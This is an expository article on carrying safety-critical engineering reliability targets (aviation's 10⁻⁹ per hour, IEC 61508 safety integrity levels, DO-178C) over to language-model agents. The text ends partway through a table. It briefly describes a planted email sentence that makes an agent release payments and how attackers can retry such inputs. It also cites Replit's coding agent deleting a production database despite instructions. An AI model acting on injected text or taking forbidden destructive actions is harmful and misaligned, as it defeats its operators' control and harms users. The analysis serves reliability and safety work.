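# Quantitative reliability targets from safety-critical engineering applied to language-model agents

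## How safety-critical engineering sets and uses numerical targets

A quantitative reliability target is an upper limit on how often a system may fail dangerously, written as a probability per hour of operation or per use. British regulators worked out such limits for Concorde in the 1960s. Builders of process plant, machinery and railway signalling follow a comparable scheme under the international standard IEC 61508 and industry standards derived from it. The best-known target comes from aviation, where a failure that would kill several people aboard an airliner should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

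A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, and acting on the results. Its outputs vary from run to run, and users can set it tasks that nobody listed in advance. Whether anyone could hold such a system to a numerical target like aviation's depends first on what that target measures, and it measures less than outsiders tend to assume.

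### Severity and probability in civil aviation

For airliners, the US rule 14 CFR 25.1309 requires system failures to be rarer the more harm they would do. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular (AC 25.1309-1B) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one acceptable way to show that a design complies. The analysis starts from failure conditions, which are harmful states of the whole airplane, whatever mix of faults and mistakes led to them. An example is loss of all pitch control, to which a burnt-out chip in a flight computer might contribute. Engineers list the failure conditions early in the design through a functional hazard assessment, in which they go through the airplane's functions and work out what would happen if each one stopped or misbehaved. The FAA says identifying and ranking failure conditions is necessarily qualitative, and it relies on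 experienced engineers to make the list complete.

Each failure condition then gets a severity class, and the class fixes the limit.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Limit in words | Limit per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ (for reference; manufacturers need not prove it) |
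| Major | Significantly smaller margins, a crew working less efficiently, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

The probability terms also have qualitative definitions. An extremely remote condition should not occur in the lifetime of any single airplane, though it may occur a few times across all airplanes of the type. An extremely improbable condition should never occur in the whole life of the type. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA lets "on the order of" cover a factor of three for the two strictest limits, so a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ can meet a limit of 10⁻⁹.

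The probability of a failure condition "per flight hour" is the number of times engineers predict it will occur over the life of all airplanes of the type, divided by the total hours those airplanes will fly. In practice, engineers calculate the probability of the condition on a flight of average length and divide it by the flight's duration. If the failure matters only in one phase, such as landing, they must use the probability per flight as the probability per hour, without dividing by the flight's duration.

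An aircraft system must do more than meet the numerical target. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is. The FAA makes narrow exceptions, mainly for failures that any experienced engineer would dismiss as physically unrealistic, and manufacturers may not use probabilities to justify that kind of exception. A calculated value of 10⁻⁹ also does not satisfy the rule if relevant experience indicates that the condition can happen. The FAA describes its numbers as guidelines that supplement engineering judgment, for hazards that are "statistically controllable".

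The rule's probability limits do not apply to emergency lighting, or to certain failures of the equipment that helps people get out of the airplane. The FAA explains that evacuations vary so much that nobody can determine the probabilities, and that it could not define scenarios in which a manufacturer might demonstrate compliance. It instead requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations for this equipment. Even this well-established numerical scheme therefore exempts cases that vary too much to quantify, and anyone who wants to apply it to open-ended tasks has to explain why those tasks should not be exempt too.

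### Where 10⁻⁹ comes from

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a short calculation with round numbers, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that hazards in aircraft system design caused a tenth of them. For Concorde, it concluded that all such hazards together should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The Concorde standard limited this total but set no figure for individual catastrophic failure conditions.

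Checking every hazard on an aircraft against one shared ceiling turned out to be onerous. When the authority carried the scheme over into its general airworthiness requirements, it therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ per hour × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The FAA took over the British approach in 1982, and the values have stayed the same since.

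The same limit can be calculated from a fleet's total flying hours. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, supposed a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in all. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, and none of the hundred should occur in the life of the fleet, the allowed rate for each condition is again about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby added that production runs now reach the thousands and that modern aircraft fly more hours over longer lives. Two thousand aircraft on the same schedule would fly about 2 × 10⁸ hours, and if a hundred failure conditions all occurred at exactly the allowed rate, the fleet would suffer about twenty catastrophes. Aircraft do far better than that, so the limit alone cannot explain their safety record.

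The FAA keeps the old values because airplanes built to them, with fail-safe design and qualitative review, have proved acceptably safe in service. It states that the values are not accident-rate goals. Another field that copied 10⁻⁹ would therefore be using a result without the inputs behind it. The British calculation needed an accident record for the aircraft already flying and a plausible count of the ways in which a new aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe.

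### Safety integrity levels in industrial plant

Plant engineers start from a different place. Their question is how much risk remains once the ordinary controls have done their work, and how much of it a dedicated safety function has to remove. A typical safety function has a sensor that detects excess pressure in a vessel, a controller that decides to act and a valve that closes. IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998, sorts such functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives both sets of bands:

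| Level | Probability of failure on demand (functions called on less than once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (functions called on more often, or working continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The per-hour and per-demand columns are easy to confuse. The SIL 4 band extends down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, but per demand it runs from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, so giving SIL 4 as 10⁻⁹ per demand makes it at least ten thousand times stricter than it is. The columns agree once the units are converted. A function that meets one demand a year and fails on one demand in 10,000 allows 10⁻⁴ hazardous events a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, the upper edge of the per-hour SIL 4 band.

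The required level depends on how far a plant's risk exceeds what its owner or regulator will accept. Suppose pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once a year, and the owner or regulator will accept one rupture in 200 years. The safety function has to cut the risk by a factor of 200, so it may fail on no more than one demand in 200, a probability of 5 × 10⁻³, which lies in the SIL 2 band. This level applies to the function and not to the controller as a whole, and other functions running on the same controller may need different levels.

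If the analysis requires a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ per demand, engineers treat the requirement as unrealistic and redesign the plant so that less depends on the safety function. Lundteigen notes that some industries rule out SIL 4 because they doubt that anyone can build and run a function at that level, while railway signalling relies on many SIL 4 functions because it has few other ways to reduce risk.

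### Splitting a target among components

No supplier sells a component that fails only once in a billion hours, so designers reach figures like that by combining parts of ordinary reliability. They calculate the combined probability of failure with a fault tree, a diagram with the failure condition at the top and its possible causes branching out below. Small probabilities add where any one of several causes is enough (an OR gate), and probabilities multiply where several causes must occur together (an AND gate), provided the causes are independent.

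Take an invented function whose loss would be catastrophic. A main channel performs it and a standby channel takes over if the main one fails. The standby sits idle, so it can break without anyone noticing until the next check. The target might divide like this:

- Loss of the function: 10⁻⁹ per hour. Both of the following must be true (AND).
  - The main channel fails: 10⁻⁶ per hour. Any one of these is enough (OR).
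    - The sensor fails: 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour
    - The computer's hardware fails: 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour
    - The actuator fails: 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour
  - The standby is already broken: probability 10⁻³
    - It breaks at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and mechanics check it every 100 hours

The top-level split comes from the FAA, which pairs a remaining failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the hidden failure is present. The agency also allows the main channel a higher failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour if the probability that the hidden failure is present is at most 10⁻⁴, which in this example shortens the interval between checks to 10 hours.

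Each supplier now has a manageable requirement. The sensor may fail once in two million hours, and a manufacturer with thousands of similar sensors in service can compare that rate with its records. Nobody observes the billion hours in the top-level target. That figure comes from multiplying probabilities at the AND gate, which is valid only if the two channels fail independently. If the channels share a power supply that fails once in 10⁸ hours and disables both, the total becomes 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, eleven times the target. An FAA reviewer would reject the design before calculating that total, because the FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

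A pair of failures can meet the limit on combined probability and still be unacceptable because one of them is too likely to be present undetected. In the FAA's worked example, one pair has a combined probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 2.5-hour flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is below the limit for catastrophic failures. The pair still doesn't comply, because the probability that the hidden failure is present is four in a thousand, and the maximum allowed is one in a thousand. On as many as four flights in a thousand, a single further failure would be catastrophic, and no one aboard would know the airplane was in that condition.

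### Random and systematic failures

The entries at the bottom of the tree are all hardware. The FAA asks for each part's failure rate during the period when it is constant, after early failures have passed and before wear sets in, preferably taken from the service history of similar parts in a similar environment. Engineers call these failures random. Heat, vibration or fatigue breaks some units sooner than others, and no one can predict which will fail next, but the average rate across a large population is steady.

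Software fails because of mistakes in its specification, design or code, not because it wears out, and every copy contains the mistake from the first day. These are systematic failures, which recur whenever the triggering conditions recur. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. It works 65,535 times, but on the next run the counter wraps round to zero and the output is wrong. A tester who stopped after 65,535 runs would have seen no sign of the fault. Another program in the paper mishandles leap days. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing, then failed on 29 February 2020.

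Researchers disagree about whether statistical methods apply to failures of this kind. In a 2016 paper, Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood accepted that a program which fails in given circumstances will always fail when those circumstances repeat exactly. But they argued that because nobody knows when the fatal input will arrive, the failures look random from the outside and can be described with probability. Daniels and Tudor reply that the usual models also assume the same chance of success on every run, and that stored data and a changing environment break this assumption. They concede that it may hold for a simple interlock that keeps no memory between runs. Tudor's company sells a verification tool of the kind their paper recommends as the alternative, but their examples of the counter and the leap day do not depend on the tool. Those examples show that a record without failures can mislead,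 but they do not refute Ladkin and Littlewood's argument about uncertain inputs.

The FAA does not quantify the likelihood of design errors. For a simple system, it accepts that exhaustive testing and direct inspection can expose them. For a complex or highly integrated system, engineers may be unable to determine all the states the system can enter, or the tests may be too many to run. The manufacturer may then use development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The FAA also does not consider it feasible to quantify the mistakes of pilots and mechanics, so it assesses whether the crew will recognise the warning and can do the required task without excessive workload.

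Process industries had a similar argument when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s. Safety engineers trusted hardwired relays, whose behaviour they could follow. In Lundteigen's account, they objected that software was opaque and hard to verify, that its faults could stay hidden until a rare operating condition triggered them, and that later modifications could introduce new ones. To address these concerns, IEC 61508 specifies both a failure-probability band for each safety integrity level (SIL) and requirements for architecture, software development, tools, procedures and staff competence. These requirements grow stricter with the level, and Part 3 of the standard contains those for software. Lundteigen says engineers need the level as well as the probability because the probability leaves out some types of failure and gives designers little guidance on how to build the system.

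### What a development assurance level promises

Aviation grades the rigour of this work by development assurance level. A function's level depends on the severity of the worst failure condition it could contribute to. SAE International's guideline ARP4754, now at revision B, covers the aircraft and its systems. The main document for software is DO-178C, which the US body RTCA published in 2011. Its levels run from A, for software whose failure could lead to a catastrophic condition, through B for hazardous and C for major conditions, down to E.

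The European regulator, EASA, accepted DO-178C as one means of compliance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). EASA describes the guidance as objectives for the software's life cycle, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been satisfied. For instance, a developer of Level A software must derive tests from the written requirements and show that those tests exercise the code's branching logic to a demanding standard. This exposes code that no such test can reach and requirements too vague to generate tests.

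The objectives do not include failure rates. In the previous edition, DO-178B, Rushby counted 66 objectives at Level A, 65 at Level B, 57 at Level C and 28 at Level D. Some at each level are reserved for people independent of the development team. From Level B to Level A, the maximum rate allowed for the associated failure condition falls a hundredfold, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per hour, but only one objective is added.

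The claim that Level A software has a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is common but wrong. It is inferred from two requirements: catastrophic conditions carry a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and software that could cause them must be Level A. DO-178C rejects this inference. In the passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, it states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software", and that safety assessors cannot use rates based on software levels as they use hardware failure rates. It also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics, on the grounds that the methods then available did not produce results that could be trusted. The 10⁻⁹ at the top of an aircraft fault tree therefore describes hardware failures and assumes that the design is right, an assumption that development assurance supports.

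IEC 61508 allows more use of statistics. Daniels and Tudor report that Part 3 recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it when developers validate the software aspects of a SIL 4 system. An informative annex to Part 7 lists how much failure-free operation would qualify existing software for each SIL. Part 7 also warns that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. The two traditions therefore differ on whether software can have a measured failure rate, and neither derives one from the development process.

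That leaves a puzzle, which Rushby calls a conundrum. If the objectives are all about correctness, why should meeting more of them make software fit for jobs that tolerate fewer failures? His answer builds on earlier work by Littlewood and others. Suppose that assurance aims at perfection, in the sense that the software will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. No one can be certain of perfection, but an assessor can hold a degree of belief in it, and more evidence should raise that belief. For software that acts on demand, it follows that:

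P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Nuclear and aircraft regulators treat the two terms differently. Nuclear regulators set the first term to 1, assuming the protection software has faults, and require enough random testing to show that the second term is below about 10⁻³. Aircraft certifiers in effect set the second term to 1 and rely entirely on the first. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would then require odds of a billion to one that Level A software is perfect, which Rushby did not believe. The software in several known in-flight incidents had run for far fewer than a billion hours, so he inferred an overall failure rate of perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. If heavy whole-aircraft testing, for which developers claim no credit, accounts for a factor of 10⁻³, then Level A reduces the probability of imperfection only to about 10⁻⁴. These rough figures come from a handful of events,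 and he offered them only as plausible, but they put the likely failure rate of Level A software a hundred times above the figure people attach to it.

The accident record looks better than that, partly because of how people keep it. After nearly 30 years of service under DO-178B and its successor, Daniels and Tudor wrote that no passenger airliner had been lost because such software failed to implement its requirements correctly. That claim doesn't cover accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified. When an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, the ground spoilers and thrust reversers had deployed late because the software was waiting, as specified, for both main landing gear struts to register the airplane's weight. On the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software known as MCAS also followed its requirements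 when it trimmed the nose fully down after an angle-of-attack sensor had failed.

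## What a numerical requirement for an agent would have to specify

The software in the Warsaw and 737 MAX accidents followed its specification, so a limit on departures from specification would not have counted either accident as a failure. The requirement "The agent shall fail with probability below X" is just as uninformative unless it also specifies the unit of exposure, the definition of failure, its severity, the inputs the agent will meet, the confidence required, and the exact version under test. Aviation already specifies nearly all of these. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) works through a similar list for language-model services such as customer support, but leaves full agents to further research.

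### The unit of exposure

Aviation measures failure rates per flight hour, and one hour of airline flying is much like another. An agent's hours vary more, since it might make 20 tool calls in an hour or 2,000, and its operator can run a thousand copies at once. At 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, aviation's limit for a major failure condition, one agent working around the clock would fail about once in 11 years, while a thousand copies would fail about 88 times a year in total. Anyone who sets an hourly limit therefore also needs to estimate the total hours across the whole deployment, as aviation does for a fleet.

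A task is closer to what users care about, but the requirement must define where it begins and ends. In Zhao's example of a billing dispute, the conversation starts with a new request and ends with an answer, a referral to a human, abandonment by the customer or a preset limit on length. The requirement must specify how to score each ending and what the system may remember for the next customer. For an agent, Zhao suggests that the unit may have to be the complete run, with stated conditions for stopping and resetting. Tool calls are the easiest unit to count because software already logs them, but a call that looks correct by itself can be wrong given what the agent did ten calls earlier.

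### Converting a limit per hour into a limit per call

The units are convertible if the failure process is simple enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out the conversion at NASA for control programs that run 10 to 100 times a second. Suppose every input has the same probability p of causing a failure, whatever happened on the inputs before it. The chance of getting through n inputs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that handles K inputs an hour for t hours meets Kt of them, so its probability of failing at least once is

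P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

The approximation is accurate when p is small and Kt is large. Solving for p gives the limit per input:

p = −ln(1 − P) / (Kt)

For small P, −ln(1 − P) is almost equal to P, so the formula amounts to dividing the limit by the number of actions. An agent with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour and 200 tool calls an hour may fail on about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of its calls, or one in 20 million. The same division gives the allowance per call for aviation's other limits and for slower or faster agents:

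| Limit per hour | 20 calls an hour | 200 calls an hour | 2,000 calls an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |

Flight control requires a far lower failure probability per input because its inputs arrive so fast. Butler and Finelli calculated a limit of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input for a system that receives ten inputs a second and has a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight.

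The table also shows that an hourly limit, unlike a limit per task, becomes harder to meet when the agent works faster. If a company switches to a model that works ten times faster, each call must be ten times more reliable to meet the same hourly limit, even though the agent does the same work.

The formula assumes that p stays constant and that any single bad input counts as a system failure. Both assumptions fit agents badly. An agent carries its earlier results forward, so its 150th call starts from a different state than its first. Butler and Finelli point out that if p changes during a mission, a tester has to estimate it separately for each point in time, after putting the system into a random state typical of that point. An agent may also notice a wrong call and undo it, or do harm through a series of calls that each look acceptable. The figure of 5 × 10⁻⁸ is therefore best treated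 as an average allowance, useful for seeing how strict an hourly limit is.

### What counts as failure, and how bad it is

The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, whether it stops working or malfunctions. Designers decide what a part is intended to do long before the airplane flies, but users often tell an agent what they intend in one typed sentence, minutes before it acts.

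Some failures are obvious, such as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, a case cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The requirement would have to specify in advance whether less obvious outcomes count as failures, such as an agent declining a request or passing it to a human. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, argue for defining failure by its effect on the user. Telephone companies traditionally did this by setting separate limits on the frequency of dropped calls and on the frequency and total duration of outages. The approach suits agents because losing a file affects the user the same way whether the cause was the model, a tool or an ambiguous instruction. Harmful side effects would also have to count as failures, even when the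 agent's final answer is right.

Someone then has to judge each outcome, and judges make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark for agents, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, including wrong answer keys. Language models that grade other models' work tend to favour longer answers and their own output. If a judge wrongly marks one acceptable outcome in a thousand as a failure, a flawless agent will appear to fail at a rate of 10⁻³. People can recheck the flagged cases and remove the false alarms, but missed failures are harder to find because they are among thousands of outcomes that nobody rechecks.

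A requirement would also have to define levels of severity, which aviation does with a table. Rabanser and colleagues graded agents' rule violations as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. These weights allow violations to be averaged, but the researchers left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Setting a separate limit for each severity class, as aviation does, avoids this problem.

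An agent's severity classes are hard to fix in advance because they depend on what systems and data it can access. A delete command that is trivial in a temporary folder would be catastrophic in a hospital's patient records. An operator who connects another tool can add failure conditions without changing the model. The FAA also warns that failure conditions which are minor or major individually can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. Aircraft engineers look for such combinations among a known set of functions, but an open-ended agent has no complete list of functions.

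### Operational profile and operational design domain

A failure probability is an average over inputs, so it depends on which inputs arrive and how often. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system will receive in use. The operational design domain, a term from automated driving, is the stated set of conditions in which an operator may use the system. A car's domain might include motorways in light rain, while its profile would also give the share of driving done in light rain.

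Aviation has close equivalents of both. The flight manual sets out the airplane's normal operating envelope, and certification standards and precedent limit how severe the weather and other outside conditions in the analysis must be. For frequencies, the FAA publishes accepted probabilities for environmental factors, flight conditions and airplane configurations. The Netherlands Aerospace Centre supported these probabilities with four reports between 2002 and 2017.

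Nobody publishes a table of how often people will make each kind of request of a general-purpose agent, and the mix can greatly change how often the agent fails. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) estimates reliability by weighting test results according to expected use. In its evaluation, as Zhao reports, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions were of the first kind and 10% of the second, GPT-4o would fail about 13% of the time. With the opposite mix, it would fail about 41% of the time.

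A list of known faults can't replace the profile. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Testers who look for an agent's weaknesses produce the same kind of list, which is useful for repairs but doesn't give a failure rate by itself.

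An agent's reliability can also depend on how a request is worded. Sclar and colleagues, whom Zhao cites, changed the formatting of prompts without changing their meaning and found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points in the older model LLaMA-2-13B. Current agents are less fragile, but wording still affects them. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models five paraphrases of each task and found that sensitivity to wording varied substantially between models, though most handled simulated tool faults well. A profile that lists "cancel a booking" as a type of request would also need to include how customers phrase it.

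An agent's input includes the user's request and every web page, file and error message the agent reads while working, and its own actions partly determine which of these it reads. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that for software with memory, an "input" may mean everything since the last restart. They confine their method to tasks that each begin in a fresh session, and say that agentic workflows break its assumption of independent tasks. Use also changes over time. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2000 that office software often changes how its users work. People who find that an agent handles easy jobs well will probably give it harder ones.

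An operational design domain is easier to write because it needs no frequencies. An operator can list the permitted tasks, languages, tools and spending limits. Something must then detect when the agent is about to leave the domain. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes a separate layer for this. Its worked example of a caregiving robot assumes that the layer works with probability 0.90 when nobody is attacking it. This figure is an illustration and is not meant to certify a real system. A safety function that failed on one demand in ten would be at the weakest edge of SIL 1.

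### Confidence and version

The permitted failure probability and the required confidence are separate numbers. Zhao's hypothetical support service must have a probability of serious failure below 2.5% per conversation, and testing must show this with 95% confidence. If testers estimate the probability at 1.8%, with an upper confidence bound of 2.9%, the service doesn't pass, although its true failure probability may well be below the limit. Aviation relies more on caution than on a confidence percentage. The FAA asks for a "sufficiently conservative showing" and a justification of the assumptions, data and methods behind any calculation.

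A figure such as "95%" in a requirement for an agent covers only the uncertainty that the statistical model includes. More testing won't correct an unrepresentative profile or a biased judge. Zhao warns that 2,000 test conversations may carry much less information than 2,000 independent trials if many of them share a customer, a document or a server fault.

The result also applies to only one version of the system. An aircraft's approval assumes that the manufacturer builds it to the approved design and that airlines operate and maintain it by approved procedures. Littlewood and Strigini described the British nuclear industry as treating any changed program as a new one, whose reliability has to be demonstrated from scratch. For a language-model service, the version includes the model's weights, standing instructions, sampling settings, filters and the sources it searches. For an agent, it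 also includes tools, stored memory and permissions.

A company can freeze the parts it owns, but not the websites its agent visits, and it may not control the model. In a 2023 study that Zhao cites, Chen and colleagues found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. Under the nuclear rule, each such change would invalidate the earlier evidence. Zhao instead proposes monitoring lightly between full test campaigns and listing in advance the changes that require a new campaign. This is more practical, but it leaves open how much old evidence still applies after a small change, and nobody has yet validated the whole scheme.

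### Whether random sampling gives an agent a failure rate

Language models produce text by repeatedly drawing the next word or word fragment from a probability distribution. If chance is built into the agent, perhaps it has a failure rate, as a pressure sensor does, and engineers can enter that rate at the bottom of a fault tree.

The premise is true. Given the same input each time, an agent might fail on three runs out of ten. If q(x) is the probability that the agent fails on input x, and w(x) is the share of use that x makes up, the overall failure probability is

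p = Σ w(x) q(x)

An agent's q(x) can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, whereas for ordinary software it is always 0 or 1. The variation remains even at temperature zero, the setting that turns off random sampling. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times at temperature zero, except on reasoning models that don't offer the setting, and agents that could solve a task still often failed to do so consistently. Small rounding differences and the load on shared servers can change the output.

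But software can have a failure probability without internal randomness. Uncertainty about which inputs will arrive is enough, as Ladkin and Littlewood argued, so the sum above is meaningful with or without sampling. To treat an agent as hardware, engineers also need copies that fail independently and a failure rate that carries over from one similar use to another.

Consider two invented agents that both fail on 20% of runs. Agent A has a one-in-five chance of failing on every input. Agent B always fails on a fifth of the inputs and never on the rest. A benchmark that runs each task once would give them the same expected score. Now run each agent twice on the same input. The probability that both runs fail is the average of q(x)², which equals

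p² + the variance of q(x) across inputs

For Agent A the variance is zero, and both runs fail 4% of the time. For Agent B the variance is 0.16, and both runs fail 20% of the time, so the second attempt does not help. The consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use does distinguish the two agents. It averages (2s − 1)² over tasks, where s is the success rate on a task, and would give Agent A 0.36 and Agent B the maximum score of 1.

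Agent A resembles hardware. Its failure rate is the same for every user, and its copies fail independently. Agent B behaves like conventional software with a bug. A customer who never sends the inputs that trigger the bug will never see the agent fail. But if a supplier changes an invoice layout in a way that triggers it, every copy will mishandle that layout, because the copies have identical weights. Two sensors of the same design, by contrast, usually break at different times.

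Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. They vary from run to run, but their sensitivity to wording and the large differences between test sets show that q(x) is far from uniform. A measured failure rate is therefore valid for a stated version and profile. Without evidence about how the failures cluster, an engineer could not apply it to a different profile or square it to estimate how often two copies would both fail.

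### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Everything so far assumes that inputs arrive with some stable frequency, but an attacker can choose them. Suppose an agent that reads suppliers' emails fails on ordinary emails with probability 10⁻⁶, and one of those failures is caused by a sentence that always makes it release a payment. Once a thief discovers the sentence, the failure probability on the thief's emails is 1. The agent hasn't changed, but the weights w(x) are now concentrated on the worst input the thief could find.

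Past frequencies don't help much here, because attackers respond to defences. If the operator blocks the sentence, the thief will look for another. The thief can also retry the same input, because the agent's outputs are sampled. An input that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts.

A probability becomes meaningful again if the requirement states what the attacker knows, which inputs they control, how many attempts they get and how they adapt. Testers could then estimate how often an agent leaks a password to someone who can edit one web page and try a hundred times. That figure is conditional on the attack, and the test doesn't estimate how many such attackers there are or what a cleverer one would do. Zhao recommends worst-case or game-theoretic reasoning for security claims, because an adaptive attacker need not follow the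 operational profile.

Aviation excludes deliberate attacks from its failure probabilities. The FAA's definition of an external event covers lightning, bird strikes and baggage fires but excludes sabotage, and separate industry documents cover airworthiness security. Rabanser and colleagues also exclude attacks from their measurements. The omission matters more for agents, because a saboteur usually needs access to the airplane or its systems, whereas anyone who can send an email or publish a web page may be able to put instructions in front of an agent.

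### Two drafted requirements

How many blanks an author can fill depends mostly on the job. Take an agent that sorts written supply requests at a military depot into a fixed set of queues and can do nothing else. A requirement for it might read:

> When version 4 of the sorting agent, including its model, instructions, tools and settings, receives an urgent medical request, the probability that it sends the request to a routine queue shall be below 10⁻³. Two supply officers decide the correct queue. The limit applies to requests on the standard form from authenticated units, in the mix the depot recorded last year. Tests must show compliance with 95% confidence. A change of version, form or mix requires a new assessment.

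The choice of unit changes how many errors the limit permits. If the depot receives 500 requests a day and ten are urgent medical ones, a limit of 10⁻³ per urgent request permits one misrouted urgent request every 100 days, while 10⁻³ per request would permit one every two days. Whether one every 100 days is tolerable depends on how quickly a clerk would notice the mistake and how the delay would affect patients. The depot would use the same two factors to set the severity class.

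The depot can't fully specify the requests the agent will receive. Last year's mix may be a poor guide to the first week of a war, when volume jumps and units write in a hurry. The depot can cap the daily volume in the operational design domain and send the excess to clerks, but it would have to guess the wartime profile. Authentication guards against outsiders who forge requests, but not against insiders or an enemy who has taken over a unit's account.

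Now take an agent at a headquarters that receives an objective in plain words, gathers information with whatever tools seem useful, and issues orders for transport and supplies. The same sentence comes out like this:

> Version 4 of the planning agent, with tools and data sources ______, shall cause ______ with probability below ______ per ______, when given objectives in the proportions ______. Tests must show with 95% confidence that the agent complies.

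| Blank | Sorting agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | One urgent medical request | Unsettled: a plan may take an hour or run for weeks while officers revise the objective |
| Failure | Wrong queue | Mostly empty: a sound plan can fail through bad luck, and a poor one can succeed |
| Severity | Delay to medical supplies | Empty until someone lists what the agent's orders could cause |
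| Operational profile | Last year's records, weak for wartime | Empty: no record of future objectives, and the enemy influences the conditions |
| Confidence | 95%, for the recorded mix | The number is there, but testers have no defined population to sample from |
| Version | The depot can freeze it | Only partly fixed: outside data and services keep changing |
| Attacker | Authenticated senders only | Empty without a model of what the enemy can plant in the agent's sources |

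More testing wouldn't fill most of the right-hand column, because testers need those entries before they can begin. The headquarters could narrow the job until it resembled sorting, but the agent would lose the flexibility that made it attractive. The headquarters could also write a complete requirement for a simpler function alongside the agent, such as a program that blocks any fuel order above a set quantity unless an officer has approved it. Each oversized order would then count as one demand, and each unapproved oversized order that got through would count as a failure. A limit on how often that program may fail would cap one kind of harm but would not measure the quality of the agent's plans.

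## How errors compound over a task with many steps

A program that blocks unapproved fuel orders makes one decision per order, while a planning agent makes hundreds before anyone sees a result, and an early mistake can spoil the steps that follow. Butler and Finelli's formula turned a limit on the failure probability of a whole mission into a limit for each input. Given the failure probability at each step, the same formula gives the chance that an agent completes a whole task.

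### Independent steps

If steps go wrong independently with probability e, and one wrong step ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is

P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes only 37% of 100-step tasks.

| Error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
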